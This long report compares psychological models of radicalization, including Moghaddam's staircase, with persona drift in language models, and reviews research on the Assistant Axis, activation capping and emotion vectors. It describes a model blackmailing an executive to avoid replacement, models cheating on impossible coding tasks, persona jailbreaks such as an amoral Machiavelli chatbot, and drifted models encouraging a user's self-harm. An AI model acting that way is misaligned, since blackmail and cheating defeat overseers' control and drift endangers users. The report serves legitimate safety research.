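# Psychological models of radicalization and whether they describe persona drift in language models

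## What radicalization models explain, what persona drift is, and how the two can be compared

Radicalization is a process by which a person or group comes to hold more extreme views, to accept or use violence for them, or both. Psychologists built most of their models of it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when governments wanted to know how people with unremarkable lives end up planning bombings. In the past few years, researchers have described something that sounds related in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They call it persona drift. Over a long conversation, a model can stop behaving like the helpful assistant its developer trained, take on a different character, state new convictions and sometimes act on them. Some researchers also use the word "radicalization" for AI. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports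 experiments in which some AI agents try to persuade others, and the persuaded agents then express more extreme beliefs.

This report is about persona drift, in which the model changes and the person using it is part of its surroundings. A separate literature covers whether chatbots radicalize the people who use them. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026) proposes four stages through which recommendation algorithms, bot swarms and AI companions may move a vulnerable person toward violence, and The New Republic cites a count of at least five cases worldwide in which lone attackers consulted chatbots beforehand.

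### Why so few people act

*The trouble with radicalization* (Neumann, 2013) defines radicalization as the process whereby people become extremists. But "extremist" can mean someone whose ideas run against a society's core values or someone whose methods disregard the lives and rights of others, and a person can fit one description without fitting the other. Official definitions differ on the same point. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police described only a movement from mainstream beliefs to extremist views, while the British government's 2009 definition included both supporting terrorism and going on to join a terrorist group.

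*Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) compares how many people in Britain and the United States hold radical opinions with how many act on them. In polls, at least five percent of Muslims in the two countries said suicide bombing of civilians in defense of Islam is often or sometimes justified, which comes to about 50,000 adults in each country. The number who took any part in jihadist violence is perhaps in the hundreds. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. They add that some people join in violence without holding radical ideas, for revenge or out of love for a friend, so opinion and action need separate explanations.

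Models of radicalization have to explain why so few people turn to violence, and the obvious explanations had failed before most of the models existed. By 1981 the political scientist Martha Crenshaw had found that mental illness is no more common among terrorists than among other people of similar background, and that many terrorists of the 1970s came from middle-class and professional families. Grievance does not distinguish terrorists either. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a comparison of 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslim radicals who had stayed non-violent. Both groups had experienced some exclusion, distrusted their governments and hated Western foreign policy. The path to violence often involved peer pressure and a group code of honor under which violence earned status. Comparisons like this are scarce. Most studies start from known terrorists and look for what they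 had in common, so they don't show how many people with the same history did nothing.

Three families of theory address the gap. Stage models, such as the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's staircase to terrorism, describe radicalization as a fixed series of steps, with fewer people reaching each one. Significance-quest theory, from Arie Kruglanski and colleagues, holds that everyone needs to matter, and that this need can lead to violence when combined with an ideology that justifies violence and a circle of people who hold that ideology. Research on identity fusion points to a bond in which a person's sense of self has merged with a group, so that the person will fight for the group as if in self-defense.

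### The dispute over the concept

Neumann reviews and answers several objections to the concept of radicalization. Andrew Hoskins and Ben O'Loughlin call radicalization a myth that suits the media and the security agencies. Mark Sedgwick objects that "radical" means nothing until someone says what counts as mainstream, which varies with the country and the decade. The terrorism specialists John Horgan and Randy Borum make the more practical complaint that research on how people acquire extreme beliefs has crowded out research on how they get involved in violence, although such beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. Neumann replies that no serious model ever treated beliefs as the only cause, and that explaining why Irish republicans blew up police stations while Tibetan separatists resisted peacefully requires saying what each movement believed.

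Neumann has the stronger argument in that exchange, but the models have less evidence behind them than their fame suggests. *Radicalisation Discourse*, Cottee's report for the UK Commission for Countering Extremism, reviewed the 50 most cited articles on radicalization and deradicalization. Thirteen used new data, and the other 37 relied mainly on secondary sources. Only one of the 50 used original interviews with terrorist offenders. Surveys of terrorism research that apply a looser test find more primary evidence. One that Cottee cites found at least some primary material in 53.8 percent of 2,552 articles.

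If a language model doesn't behave as a theory of radicalization predicts, people may not behave that way either, so the mismatch doesn't by itself show a difference between humans and machines. Sedgwick's objection is weaker for chatbots than for people. The question "Radical in relation to what?" has no fixed answer for a society, but a chatbot has a baseline that its developer chose and that researchers can measure.

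### How a chat model comes to have a character

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights in two phases. The first, called pre-training, adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. To predict this writing, the model has to predict what all sorts of people would say. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the result as a system able to simulate almost any type of character, including heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers.

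In the second phase, post-training, developers select one character from that cast. They train the model on sample conversations and reward the replies they prefer until, by default, it portrays a helpful, honest and harmless AI. This default character is the Assistant persona. A persona is whatever character a model is portraying at a given moment, including its traits, views and manner. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments on three models that post-training steers a model toward the Assistant but holds it there only loosely.

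Ordinary conversation with a released model changes its context but not its weights. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes its next reply, including the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier answers. As the model processes the context, it computes activations, which are intermediate numbers that depend on both the weights and the text. Researchers can record activations, and they can also alter them during the computation, which they call steering.

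A conversation can therefore change a model's behavior in the same way that a new input changes the result of a fixed formula. Each reply also feeds back into the context for the next one, so a model that has been a little melodramatic for ten turns is then continuing a transcript in which its character is melodramatic. Little besides this text seems to carry the change forward. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for a persistent emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity and found no evidence of one. The patterns they found were tied to particular passages of text, and the model could pick them up again later by referring back to those passages. A new conversation starts afresh unless notes or memory files bring in some of the old text.

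### What counts as persona drift

Persona drift is a language model's movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation, without any change to its weights. Lu and colleagues track it along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's activations that measures how close the current persona is to the Assistant. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced he was awakening the AI's consciousness, and Qwen 3 32B went from sensible hedging to encouraging him. In another, Llama 3.3 70B gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually supported the user's thoughts of self-harm.

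A model that plays a pirate because the user asked for one is following an instruction rather than drifting. Lu and colleagues relied on models following such instructions when they told theirs to play 275 roles to map where each persona lies in the activations. In practice, the two can be hard to separate, because a role-play may begin by request and then develop in ways nobody asked for. Only the unrequested part counts as drift. Further training also differs from drift because it changes the weights, so its effects appear in every later conversation, including those that start from an empty context.

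The literature does not use the term "persona drift" consistently. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use it as Lu and colleagues do, for a gradual move away from the personality the provider specified. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for a model's departure from any role it has been given, as the growing conversation comes to outweigh the first instruction, and cites work in which this happened within eight rounds. A model that is told to play a fanatic but slips back into being polite and balanced has drifted in this second sense, although the definition used here would count the change as the reverse of drift.

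Drift, in the sense of leaving the Assistant persona, is common but uneven. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly moved. Lu and colleagues had found that coding conversations keep a model close to the Assistant. The two findings may not conflict, because the *ContextEcho* sessions included runs of up to 1,500 steps and the models changed mainly in tone and self-description. *ContextEcho* also found that a single anchoring message largely restored the Assistant's manner. This differs greatly from radicalization in people, which nobody expects one message to undo and which scholars describe as taking months and usually years.

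The definitions also differ, because drift is defined by the character a model leaves and radicalization by the position someone moves toward. A model can therefore drift without radicalizing, for example by writing mystical verse or declaring its love. It may also be able to radicalize without drifting. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* measures outcomes such as how important a belief seems to the agent, how it rates opponents, how much money and time it commits, and whether it supports violent protest or war. None of these outcomes measures distance from the Assistant, so the results would fit equally well with an Assistant that stayed well-mannered but held more extreme opinions. The human theories could fully describe only those cases in which a model both leaves its trained character and moves toward extreme views or harmful acts.

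### Three grades of correspondence

People are poor judges of how much it means when a model writes like someone who is radicalizing, because until recently fluent language came only from other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text that resembles the products of human thought when the evidence does not support it. Researchers are also prone to this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares recent studies of scheming by AI systems with past attempts to teach apes language, and criticizes the recent studies for describing a model's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires when the model can take on whatever role the prompt suggests.

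Surface resemblance is the lowest grade of correspondence. It means only that the model's words look like those of a radicalizing person, which a transcript is enough to establish. A model should be able to produce such language because its training text contains manifestos, prison letters and novels about revolutionaries.

A functional counterpart requires that the model's behavior depend on the same causes that the human theory names. Testing this requires an experiment with a control group that varies the supposed cause and holds everything else constant. The effect should shrink when the cause is removed and persist when the wording changes. Matching human outputs is not enough. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) discusses Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts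 people's choices very well, but it often still predicts them when the task instructions are removed or replaced with misleading ones. This suggests that it is often not responding to what the people were responding to.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) suggests a less strict standard, in which psychologists look for computational analogs that play the same role in the theory as the original concept but may work by a different mechanism. An analog of anxiety, for example, might appear as hedging, negative language and hesitation. This is a reasonable way to choose what to measure, but hedging and negative language shouldn't count as an analog of anxiety until an experiment shows that threat increases them.

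A mechanistic counterpart requires an internal variable that carries the effect from cause to behavior as the theory describes. Researchers must show that the cause raises the variable, that raising the variable artificially produces the behavior, and that holding the variable down while the cause is present removes the behavior. Without the last result, the variable might be one influence among several rather than the route the effect takes. The language model does not have to compute the way a brain does. Richardson and colleagues call that requirement "hard equivalence" and set it aside as neither attainable nor desirable for AI.

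Researchers also have to show that the variable is what they call it. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) applies to emotion four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. The first, accuracy, requires that researchers' readings of the internal state be correct where the model ought to be correct. The readings should also stay consistent under rephrasing, the same method of reading should work across subjects, and the model should use the state in producing its output. Zare finds that only the last standard, use, has strong support for emotion, and that accuracy has no clear meaning, since an emotion can be fitting or unfitting but not true.

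### One claim taken through all three

Most models of radicalization include some version of the claim that unfair treatment raises hostility. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall, Imas and Nguyen, 2026) includes a note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote for a future worker. In it, the model warns of systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and urges the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". From a person this would be a sign of a grievance, but the model's note has only a surface resemblance to one. It is one text from one session, and nobody can tell from it alone whether bad treatment produced it or whether the model would have written something similar after an easy shift. The note is also not very hostile, since it ends by advising the successor to carry out the task as given.

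Going further requires a comparison with the easy shift. According to Fortune (2026), the three academics set up scenarios with different working conditions, which is the right sort of design. Testing unfairness takes some care, because overwork is different from injustice, and a longer shift also means a longer context, which can cause drift by itself. A clean test would give two groups of agents the same number of tasks and rejections, but one group would meet a rule that applies to everybody and the other a rule that applies only to it. The claim would have a functional counterpart if hostility showed in conduct, such as withholding help from whoever imposed the rule, as well as in complaints, and subsided once the rule was lifted.

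Sofroniew and colleagues' *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) is an example of the work the mechanistic grade requires. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded the activations, and extracted a vector for each emotion. They then checked that the vectors respond to meaning. In one test, they changed only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose became dangerous, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and that of "calm" fell. In another set of tests, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the rate to 72 percent,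 and steering the other way reduced it to zero. A moderate increase in the "angry" vector also led to more blackmail, but a strong increase made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as leverage.

That is good evidence that an internal variable can lead to hostile behavior, but it doesn't show that treating the model unfairly changes the variable. The "angry" vector did rise when a user asked for help exploiting young, low-income customers, but in that case the model was not the one being wronged. To establish both steps, an experimenter would have to treat the model itself unfairly, see the vector rise, and then hold it down while the unfair treatment continued. Reading the transcripts would not be enough, because a mechanism can be at work without any surface resemblance to the human case. When the researchers turned up the "desperate" vector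 during impossible programming tasks, the model cheated more, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical throughout.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even this evidence falls short. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for an episode. They argue that the vectors in Claude shift what the model writes in the way any other feature of the context does, which makes them look more like learned concepts of emotions than like emotions. This is a serious objection about emotion, but its weight for radicalization depends on the role a given theory assigns to anger. If the theory requires only that anger make retaliation more likely, a variable with that effect is enough. If it involves a grievance that stays with a person for months and affects how they see whatever they notice, then a pattern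 tied to particular passages of text is not yet a counterpart. One would also have to show that the context can sustain the grievance.

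## What happens inside a model when its persona drifts

The mechanistic grade of correspondence requires a measurement taken inside the model and a way to change what is measured. Lu and colleagues supplied both for persona drift. They worked on three models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This matters because outsiders can't read or alter the activations of a model that runs only on its maker's servers.

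### How the Assistant Axis is built

A model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Mathematically, this list is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Lu and colleagues tried to find which parts of that space the activations occupy when the model plays the Assistant and when it plays other characters.

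The researchers first drew up 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive, with help from Claude Sonnet 4. Each role had five instructions telling the model to play it, and the researchers asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which an acerbic character should answer differently from a diplomatic one. The researchers also collected 1,200 responses from the model as itself, with either no instruction or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

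Models don't always take on a role when told to, so a second model sorted the responses into those fully in character, those in which the model showed something of the role but still called itself an AI, and those with no role-playing, which the researchers dropped. For each role, they then averaged the activations at a middle layer over every token of the remaining responses to get a role vector. Averaging cancels most of what belongs to a particular question and keeps what the responses share, which is mainly the character. A role that the model sometimes played fully and sometimes partly got two vectors, so each model yielded between 377 and 463.

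Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Although the role vectors lie in a large space, only four components accounted for 70 percent of their variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component looked much the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The second, in Qwen and Llama, runs from collective characters such as a hive to individual ones. When the models answered as themselves, their activations fell almost at one end of the first component and somewhere in the middle of the others. Characters therefore seem to differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

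The researchers then computed that direction in a simpler way:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the Assistant − average of the fully played role vectors

They recommend this over the first component because the first component's meaning can vary between models. In an earlier Llama model, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

A projection measures only how far a point lies along a chosen direction. A ship's latitude, for example, gives how far north the ship is, but two ships at the same latitude can be an ocean apart. Projecting a reply's activations onto the Assistant Axis gives one number, which is high when the model is close to the Assistant persona and low when it is far from it.

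Lu and colleagues also ranked the roles by how closely their activations match the Assistant's. "Zealot" is among the five least similar roles in both Gemma and Llama. The researchers mapped character traits in the same way, and in Gemma "zealous" is one of the least similar traits, while "calm" and "moderate" are among the most similar. But zealotry is only one of many ways to be unlike the Assistant, so these rankings don't show that the axis runs from moderation to fanaticism. The fool, the hoarder and the narcissist are also in the bottom five in both models, as is the procrastinator in Llama. In Qwen, the bottom five are the poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian and eldritch being. All of these characters would be unsuitable as consultants.

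Most of this structure seems to predate the Assistant. When the researchers ran the Gemma responses through the pre-trained version of the model, before any post-training, they found nearly the same first component. They also pushed two pre-trained models toward the Assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. This fits the persona selection model, which holds that models learn characters in pre-training and that post-training selects one. The map leaves out much of what a model computes, since all the persona components together explain only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses.

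### Which conversations cause drift

To follow a persona through a conversation, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user characters and generated 20 topics per character, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. One of the therapy users was a perfectionist graduate student who felt paralyzed by minor feedback from an advisor. The model under test had no system prompt. The researchers averaged the activations of its replies at each turn and projected them onto the axis.

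In coding and writing conversations, the models moved a little but mostly stayed in the Assistant's normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well toward the other end. The broad pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. Among the tested models, Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophy than in therapy.

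The researchers then grouped the users' messages by meaning to see which ones preceded the lowest projections, since the latest message predicts fairly well where the next reply will fall. Four kinds stood out:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, for instance by accusing it of hiding behind its training
- demanding that it describe what its experience is like
- asking for writing in a specific authorial voice
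- confiding something painful

Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model near the Assistant. None of the four kinds of message that caused drift is an argument for an extreme view, and none mistreats the model as a theory of grievance would require, although the first is a little hostile.

The obvious weakness of this experiment is that its users were simulated. People read every transcript to check that it sounded natural, but the simulated users were instructed to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. Ordinary users don't have that aim, so drift may be rarer in real conversations. The instructions don't explain why drift differed between topics, because the simulated coders and the simulated patients received the same ones.

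### Distance from the Assistant and harm

A model that has left the Assistant persona may still be harmless. To test whether moving farther from the persona makes harmful answers more likely, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 openings that each put the model in character. They recorded the projection of the model's first reply. Then they followed every opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a successful ransomware attack, and counted the harmful answers.

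The farther a model was from the Assistant after the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model. A linear relationship therefore accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation between openings (the square of the correlation).

Much of the difference in how often a model gives harmful answers comes from which character it is playing. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave harmful answers considerably more often. Near the Assistant end, harmful answers were very rare whatever the role. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the Assistant persona opens up the possibility of taking on harmful traits, a modest claim that I think fits the evidence.

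This experiment also can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the role, because the same instruction moved the model away from the Assistant and assigned it the role. Separating them requires changing the model's position while keeping the instruction the same.

### Activation capping

The simplest way to push a model toward the Assistant is to add a fixed amount of the axis to the activations at every token. Lu and colleagues tried this on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training by telling it to play someone who would comply. Without the intervention, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the same questions came without a role. The intervention lowered the rate significantly. In one example, Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and explain how to disrupt businesses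 that damage the environment. It proposed vandalism and cyberattacks without the intervention, and boycotts and reports to regulators with it.

A constant push alters every reply, including those that were fine to begin with, and may damage the model's abilities. Activation capping acts only when the projection falls too low:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ (tau) is the threshold. The formula takes the smaller of h·v − τ and 0, multiplies it by v, and subtracts the result from h. If the projection is 2 and the threshold is 5, h·v − τ is −3, so the formula adds 3 times v and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. The formula also doesn't change any part of the activation at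 right angles to the axis.

"Cap" is an odd name for this method because it sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the technique to a model's written reasoning, uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one, so the method described here is a floor in that paper's terms.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of role-played and ordinary responses, roughly the Assistant's own average. Capping one layer did little, so they capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to later part of the network. Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent (roughly 50 percent in Anthropic's summary of the research), with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.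 Given the jailbreaks' original success rates, a 60 percent fall would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working.

The researchers also replayed the user messages from several conversations in which a model had gone wrong, this time with the cap on. Qwen now gave measured answers to the user who believed he was awakening its consciousness, and gently encouraged healthier behavior. Llama's replies treated the other user's suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

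### What capping shows about cause

The mechanistic grade has three tests, and the Assistant Axis does well on them as an account of losing the Assistant persona. Certain conversations lower a model's projection onto the axis. Lowering the projection artificially makes a model more willing to adopt another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but it claimed to have been born in São Paulo when the researchers steered it away from the Assistant. Keeping the projection high while the troubling conversation continued preserved the Assistant's manner.

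The evidence that a low projection causes harm is weaker. Steering away from the Assistant raised the success of jailbreaks only slightly, and those prompts already asked for a harmful character, so the experiment doesn't show that a low projection produces harm on its own. The angel example suggests that it doesn't. A low projection looks more like the loss of a restraint than like a motive, and what the model does without the restraint depends on the role or the user. In the consciousness conversation, the user supplied the theory of AI sentience, and Qwen stopped hedging as it drifted.

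Capping also reveals little about which of the Assistant's traits restrain the model. It holds the model near the Assistant's typical value at every token and across many layers, which restores everything that goes with being the Assistant, including its professional tone, caution and habit of calling itself an AI. Any of these might have prevented the harm. More frequent refusal is probably not the whole explanation, because when the researchers steered models toward the Assistant, the models mostly still engaged with the question but took the answer in a harmless direction.

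Steering sometimes changed the model's manner more than its content. In one example, Gemma had to play a radical activist who urges people to harm themselves in protest. When steered toward the Assistant, it dropped the activist's voice and added advice on seeking help, but it still wrote that drastic measures are sometimes necessary. One response is weak evidence, but if a model can radicalize without drifting, capping would be poor protection against radicalization.

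The axis could therefore correspond at most to whatever normally holds people back in the human theories. It doesn't measure conviction, grievance or attachment to a cause, and a model that becomes a zealot can have the same reading as one that becomes a mystic.

### Replications and other languages

Lu and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their work. None of their three models was among the most capable of its time, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that is now common (Qwen can reason this way, but they switched it off). They also assume that the Assistant corresponds to a straight line in activation space, though they think this is probably partly wrong.

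The measurement replicates well. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the English axis in Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity to the published axis was 0.964, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. They also tested the causal claim in nine languages with a different jailbreak, in which the model plays an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli. Steering toward the Assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51 to 23 percent, while steering away raised it to 58 percent. As before, steering toward the Assistant had the larger effect.

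Their main result casts doubt on the idea of a single distance from the Assistant. They built a separate axis in each of 30 other languages, and its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The model's ordinary, undrifted replies fell below the English capping threshold in all 30 languages when measured along the English axis, and they fell farthest in languages with little text on the web. A cap set in English would therefore alter Swahili conversations even when the model had not drifted.

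The model may be less firmly the Assistant in those languages, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks work better in them. Alternatively, the English axis may be a poor measure of the persona in those languages. Steering the model away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one, which gives the second explanation some support without ruling out the first. Yoo and colleagues found the same main trends in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, but they relied on machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

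### Measuring drift from the outside

Companies keep the activations of their newest commercial models private, so outside researchers have to judge drift from what the models write. *ContextEcho* copies a coding session partway through, asks the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language is, and then discards the copy so that the question can't influence the session. A judge model scores the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully the Assistant). To remove the effect of length alone, the paper compares this score with the same model's score after meaningless filler text of equal length. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.3 points differently after the real session than after the filler.

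*ContextEcho* found drift in coding, while Lu and colleagues found little. *ContextEcho* used longer sessions, but its larger follow-up, on 57 sessions, makes length a less likely explanation. The shift was already there at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward, and text from shuffled or unrelated sessions caused about as much of it. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference either, since Qwen 3 32B showed the effect in all 57 sessions. The two methods are probably measuring different things, and a model can apparently say it loves Python without moving toward personas such as ghosts and leviathans. Questions about the model's identity still got Assistant-like answers, and when the researchers steered a model along one internal axis, its behavioral score did not recover.

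Behavioral scores depend on which model does the judging. *ContextEcho* used five judges from different model families, which largely agreed on which models shifted more but disagreed on whether the average shift was toward or away from the Assistant. In a September 2026 extension to newer models, Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted most, by 1.20 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted at all, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell in between. Newer models are evidently not generally steadier, though the exact size of these gaps is not very reliable.

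*SPASM* (2026) measures drift in characters that a model has been assigned. The character answers questions about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and at set points during it. The method converts the answers into numerical summaries of their meaning and calculates how far apart they are. This is closer to what theories of radicalization describe, because it would detect a change of motive even if the character stayed equally far from the Assistant. But it measures only the size of a change, so a character that became more forgiving could score the same as one that became more vengeful.

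### Whether another character replaces the Assistant

Anthropic describes drift in theatrical terms, saying the Assistant may have wandered off stage and another character taken its place. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked inside two smaller models and found something less like one character replacing another. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They compared Gemma 3 4B when it answered as itself, when it played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story.

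When the model played a character, many of the Assistant's features stayed active. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 percent of replies, whether the model was answering as itself or as any of the four characters. These features were almost entirely absent from characters in stories the model wrote. During role-play, the model also entered a state that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. When they suppressed two features tied to this state, the model stopped speaking as the character and sounded like an Assistant attempting an impression.

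This state sometimes appeared when nobody had asked for role-play. One of the two features was active in about 4 percent of the model's ordinary replies, but in 23 percent when the user expressed stress and 16 percent when the user expressed anger. In some of those replies the model became theatrical and wrote stage directions for itself, and suppressing the feature restored its usual manner. The state was also more common when the emotion concerned the user or the model than when it concerned a third person. This matches the drift Lu and colleagues saw after painful disclosures, and Danilov and colleagues regard the state as a finer-grained sign of the same movement along the axis. In a small multi-turn test, Gemma entered the state at once, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually.

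If larger models work the same way, a drifted model is still partly the Assistant, which may help explain why a few practical requests can bring it back. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues recorded, a jailbreak had turned Qwen into a broker of inside information who answered every unethical question. After the user asked for enough ordinary explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the reruns. But the four characters in the smaller study were all harmless, and the Assistant's habits are obviously useful for playing a caring teacher or an obliging robot, so the study doesn't show how much of the Assistant remains when the character is a zealot.

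## The staircase model and whether drift goes in stages

Persona drift in a long conversation often looks gradual, and many psychologists describe radicalization as gradual too. The best-known description is the staircase to terrorism, which Fathali Moghaddam published in *American Psychologist* in 2005. He compares the route to terrorism to a staircase that narrows toward the top of a building. Most people stay on the ground floor, even if they feel badly treated. Those who climb see fewer choices on each higher floor, until destroying others, themselves or both seems the only choice left.

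A change can be gradual without going in stages, though. In the staircase model, people have to reach one floor before the next, and what happened to them on the lower floors affects what they do on the higher ones. If drift worked like this, developers could watch for the early stages and step in before the later ones.

### The six floors

In *The Radicalization of Homegrown Jihadists*, King and Taylor (2011) read the staircase as a decision tree, in which a person's reaction on each floor helps determine whether he goes up. On the ground floor, people compare their group with other groups. Those who feel that their group has less than it deserves (relative deprivation) move to the first floor and look for ways to improve its position. They are less likely to go further if they can rise in society and have a say in decisions that seem fair.

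People who see no legitimate way forward reach the second floor, where they direct their discontent at a target that need not be the real cause of their trouble. Moghaddam calls this displacement of aggression. In his account, the target is the West, mainly the United States. Some of these people start to consider radical action and go up to the third floor. By this point they are mostly young men. They meet others who think alike, and together they work out a moral case for terrorism. The group gives them company but draws them away from everyone else.

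On the fourth floor, climbers join a terrorist organization and take a job such as raising money, recruiting or making bombs. They come to see the world as a struggle between good and evil. The few who reach the fifth floor are willing to carry out an attack, and conformity and obedience make it easier for them. Moghaddam also thinks that people have an inborn reluctance to kill other people, and that climbers get around it by exaggerating their differences from the enemy.

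People's choices narrow as they climb the staircase. Lower down, they give up on peaceful options because those options seem closed to them. Higher up, according to *Terrorisme* (Lygre, 2009), a psychology thesis on the evidence for the staircase, the organization draws them in through isolation, secrecy, affiliation and fear. Each of these makes it harder to leave.

Moghaddam presented the staircase as a metaphor for organizing what psychologists know and guiding research, not as a formal model to test against alternatives. Lygre objects that theories nobody can falsify are hard to use as explanations. But according to Lygre, Moghaddam also treats relative deprivation as necessary and sufficient for leaving the ground floor, and displaced aggression as necessary and sufficient for leaving the second. These claims about causes and their order go beyond a metaphor, and evidence could contradict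 them.

### Whether people climb in order

Lygre searched the research literature for evidence that the process on each floor exists and that it leads to the process on the next floor. The table summarizes what she found.

| Floor | Main processes | Evidence that they exist | Evidence of a link to the next floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Relative deprivation | Literature reviews | One study |
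| First | Weighing the options for fighting unfair treatment | Literature reviews | None |
| Second | Displaced aggression | Four studies from 1950 to 1963 | None |
| Third | Moral commitment to the organization, dehumanizing the enemy | Reviews for dehumanization, nothing for moral commitment | None |
| Fourth | Indoctrination | Literature review | None |
| Fifth | Conformity, obedience, overcoming inhibitions | Reviews for conformity and obedience, single studies for inhibitions | (top floor) |

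Most of the processes have good support as general psychology, but almost no evidence connects them in Moghaddam's order. The only study of a link between floors covered 74 gay men and lesbians in Toronto. Indoctrination was the only process that earlier research had tied to terrorism, mainly in the preparation of suicide attackers. Lygre searched for exact phrases and could use only articles available through her university, so she may have missed some studies. She also found the top three floors hard to tell apart, because us-and-them thinking, attachment to the organization and the weakening of inhibitions develop on all three. Lygre, Eid and colleagues later published a critical review of the staircase, *Terrorism as a process* (2011), in the *Scandinavian Journal of Psychology*.

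King and Taylor compared the staircase with four other models and concluded that none could be called more accurate than the rest. The models differ on what comes first. Moghaddam and the psychologist Randy Borum start with deprivation and a sense of injustice. In the New York Police Department's four-stage model, a personal crisis leads someone to religion, and the belief that the West is at war with Islam takes hold only later. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman describes four factors, in no set order, that reinforce one another: moral outrage, a way of interpreting the world, personal experience that seems to confirm it, and contact with like-minded people. King and Taylor consider multi-stage models practically impossible to test as a whole, because a researcher would have to show that a person went through every stage in the right sequence.

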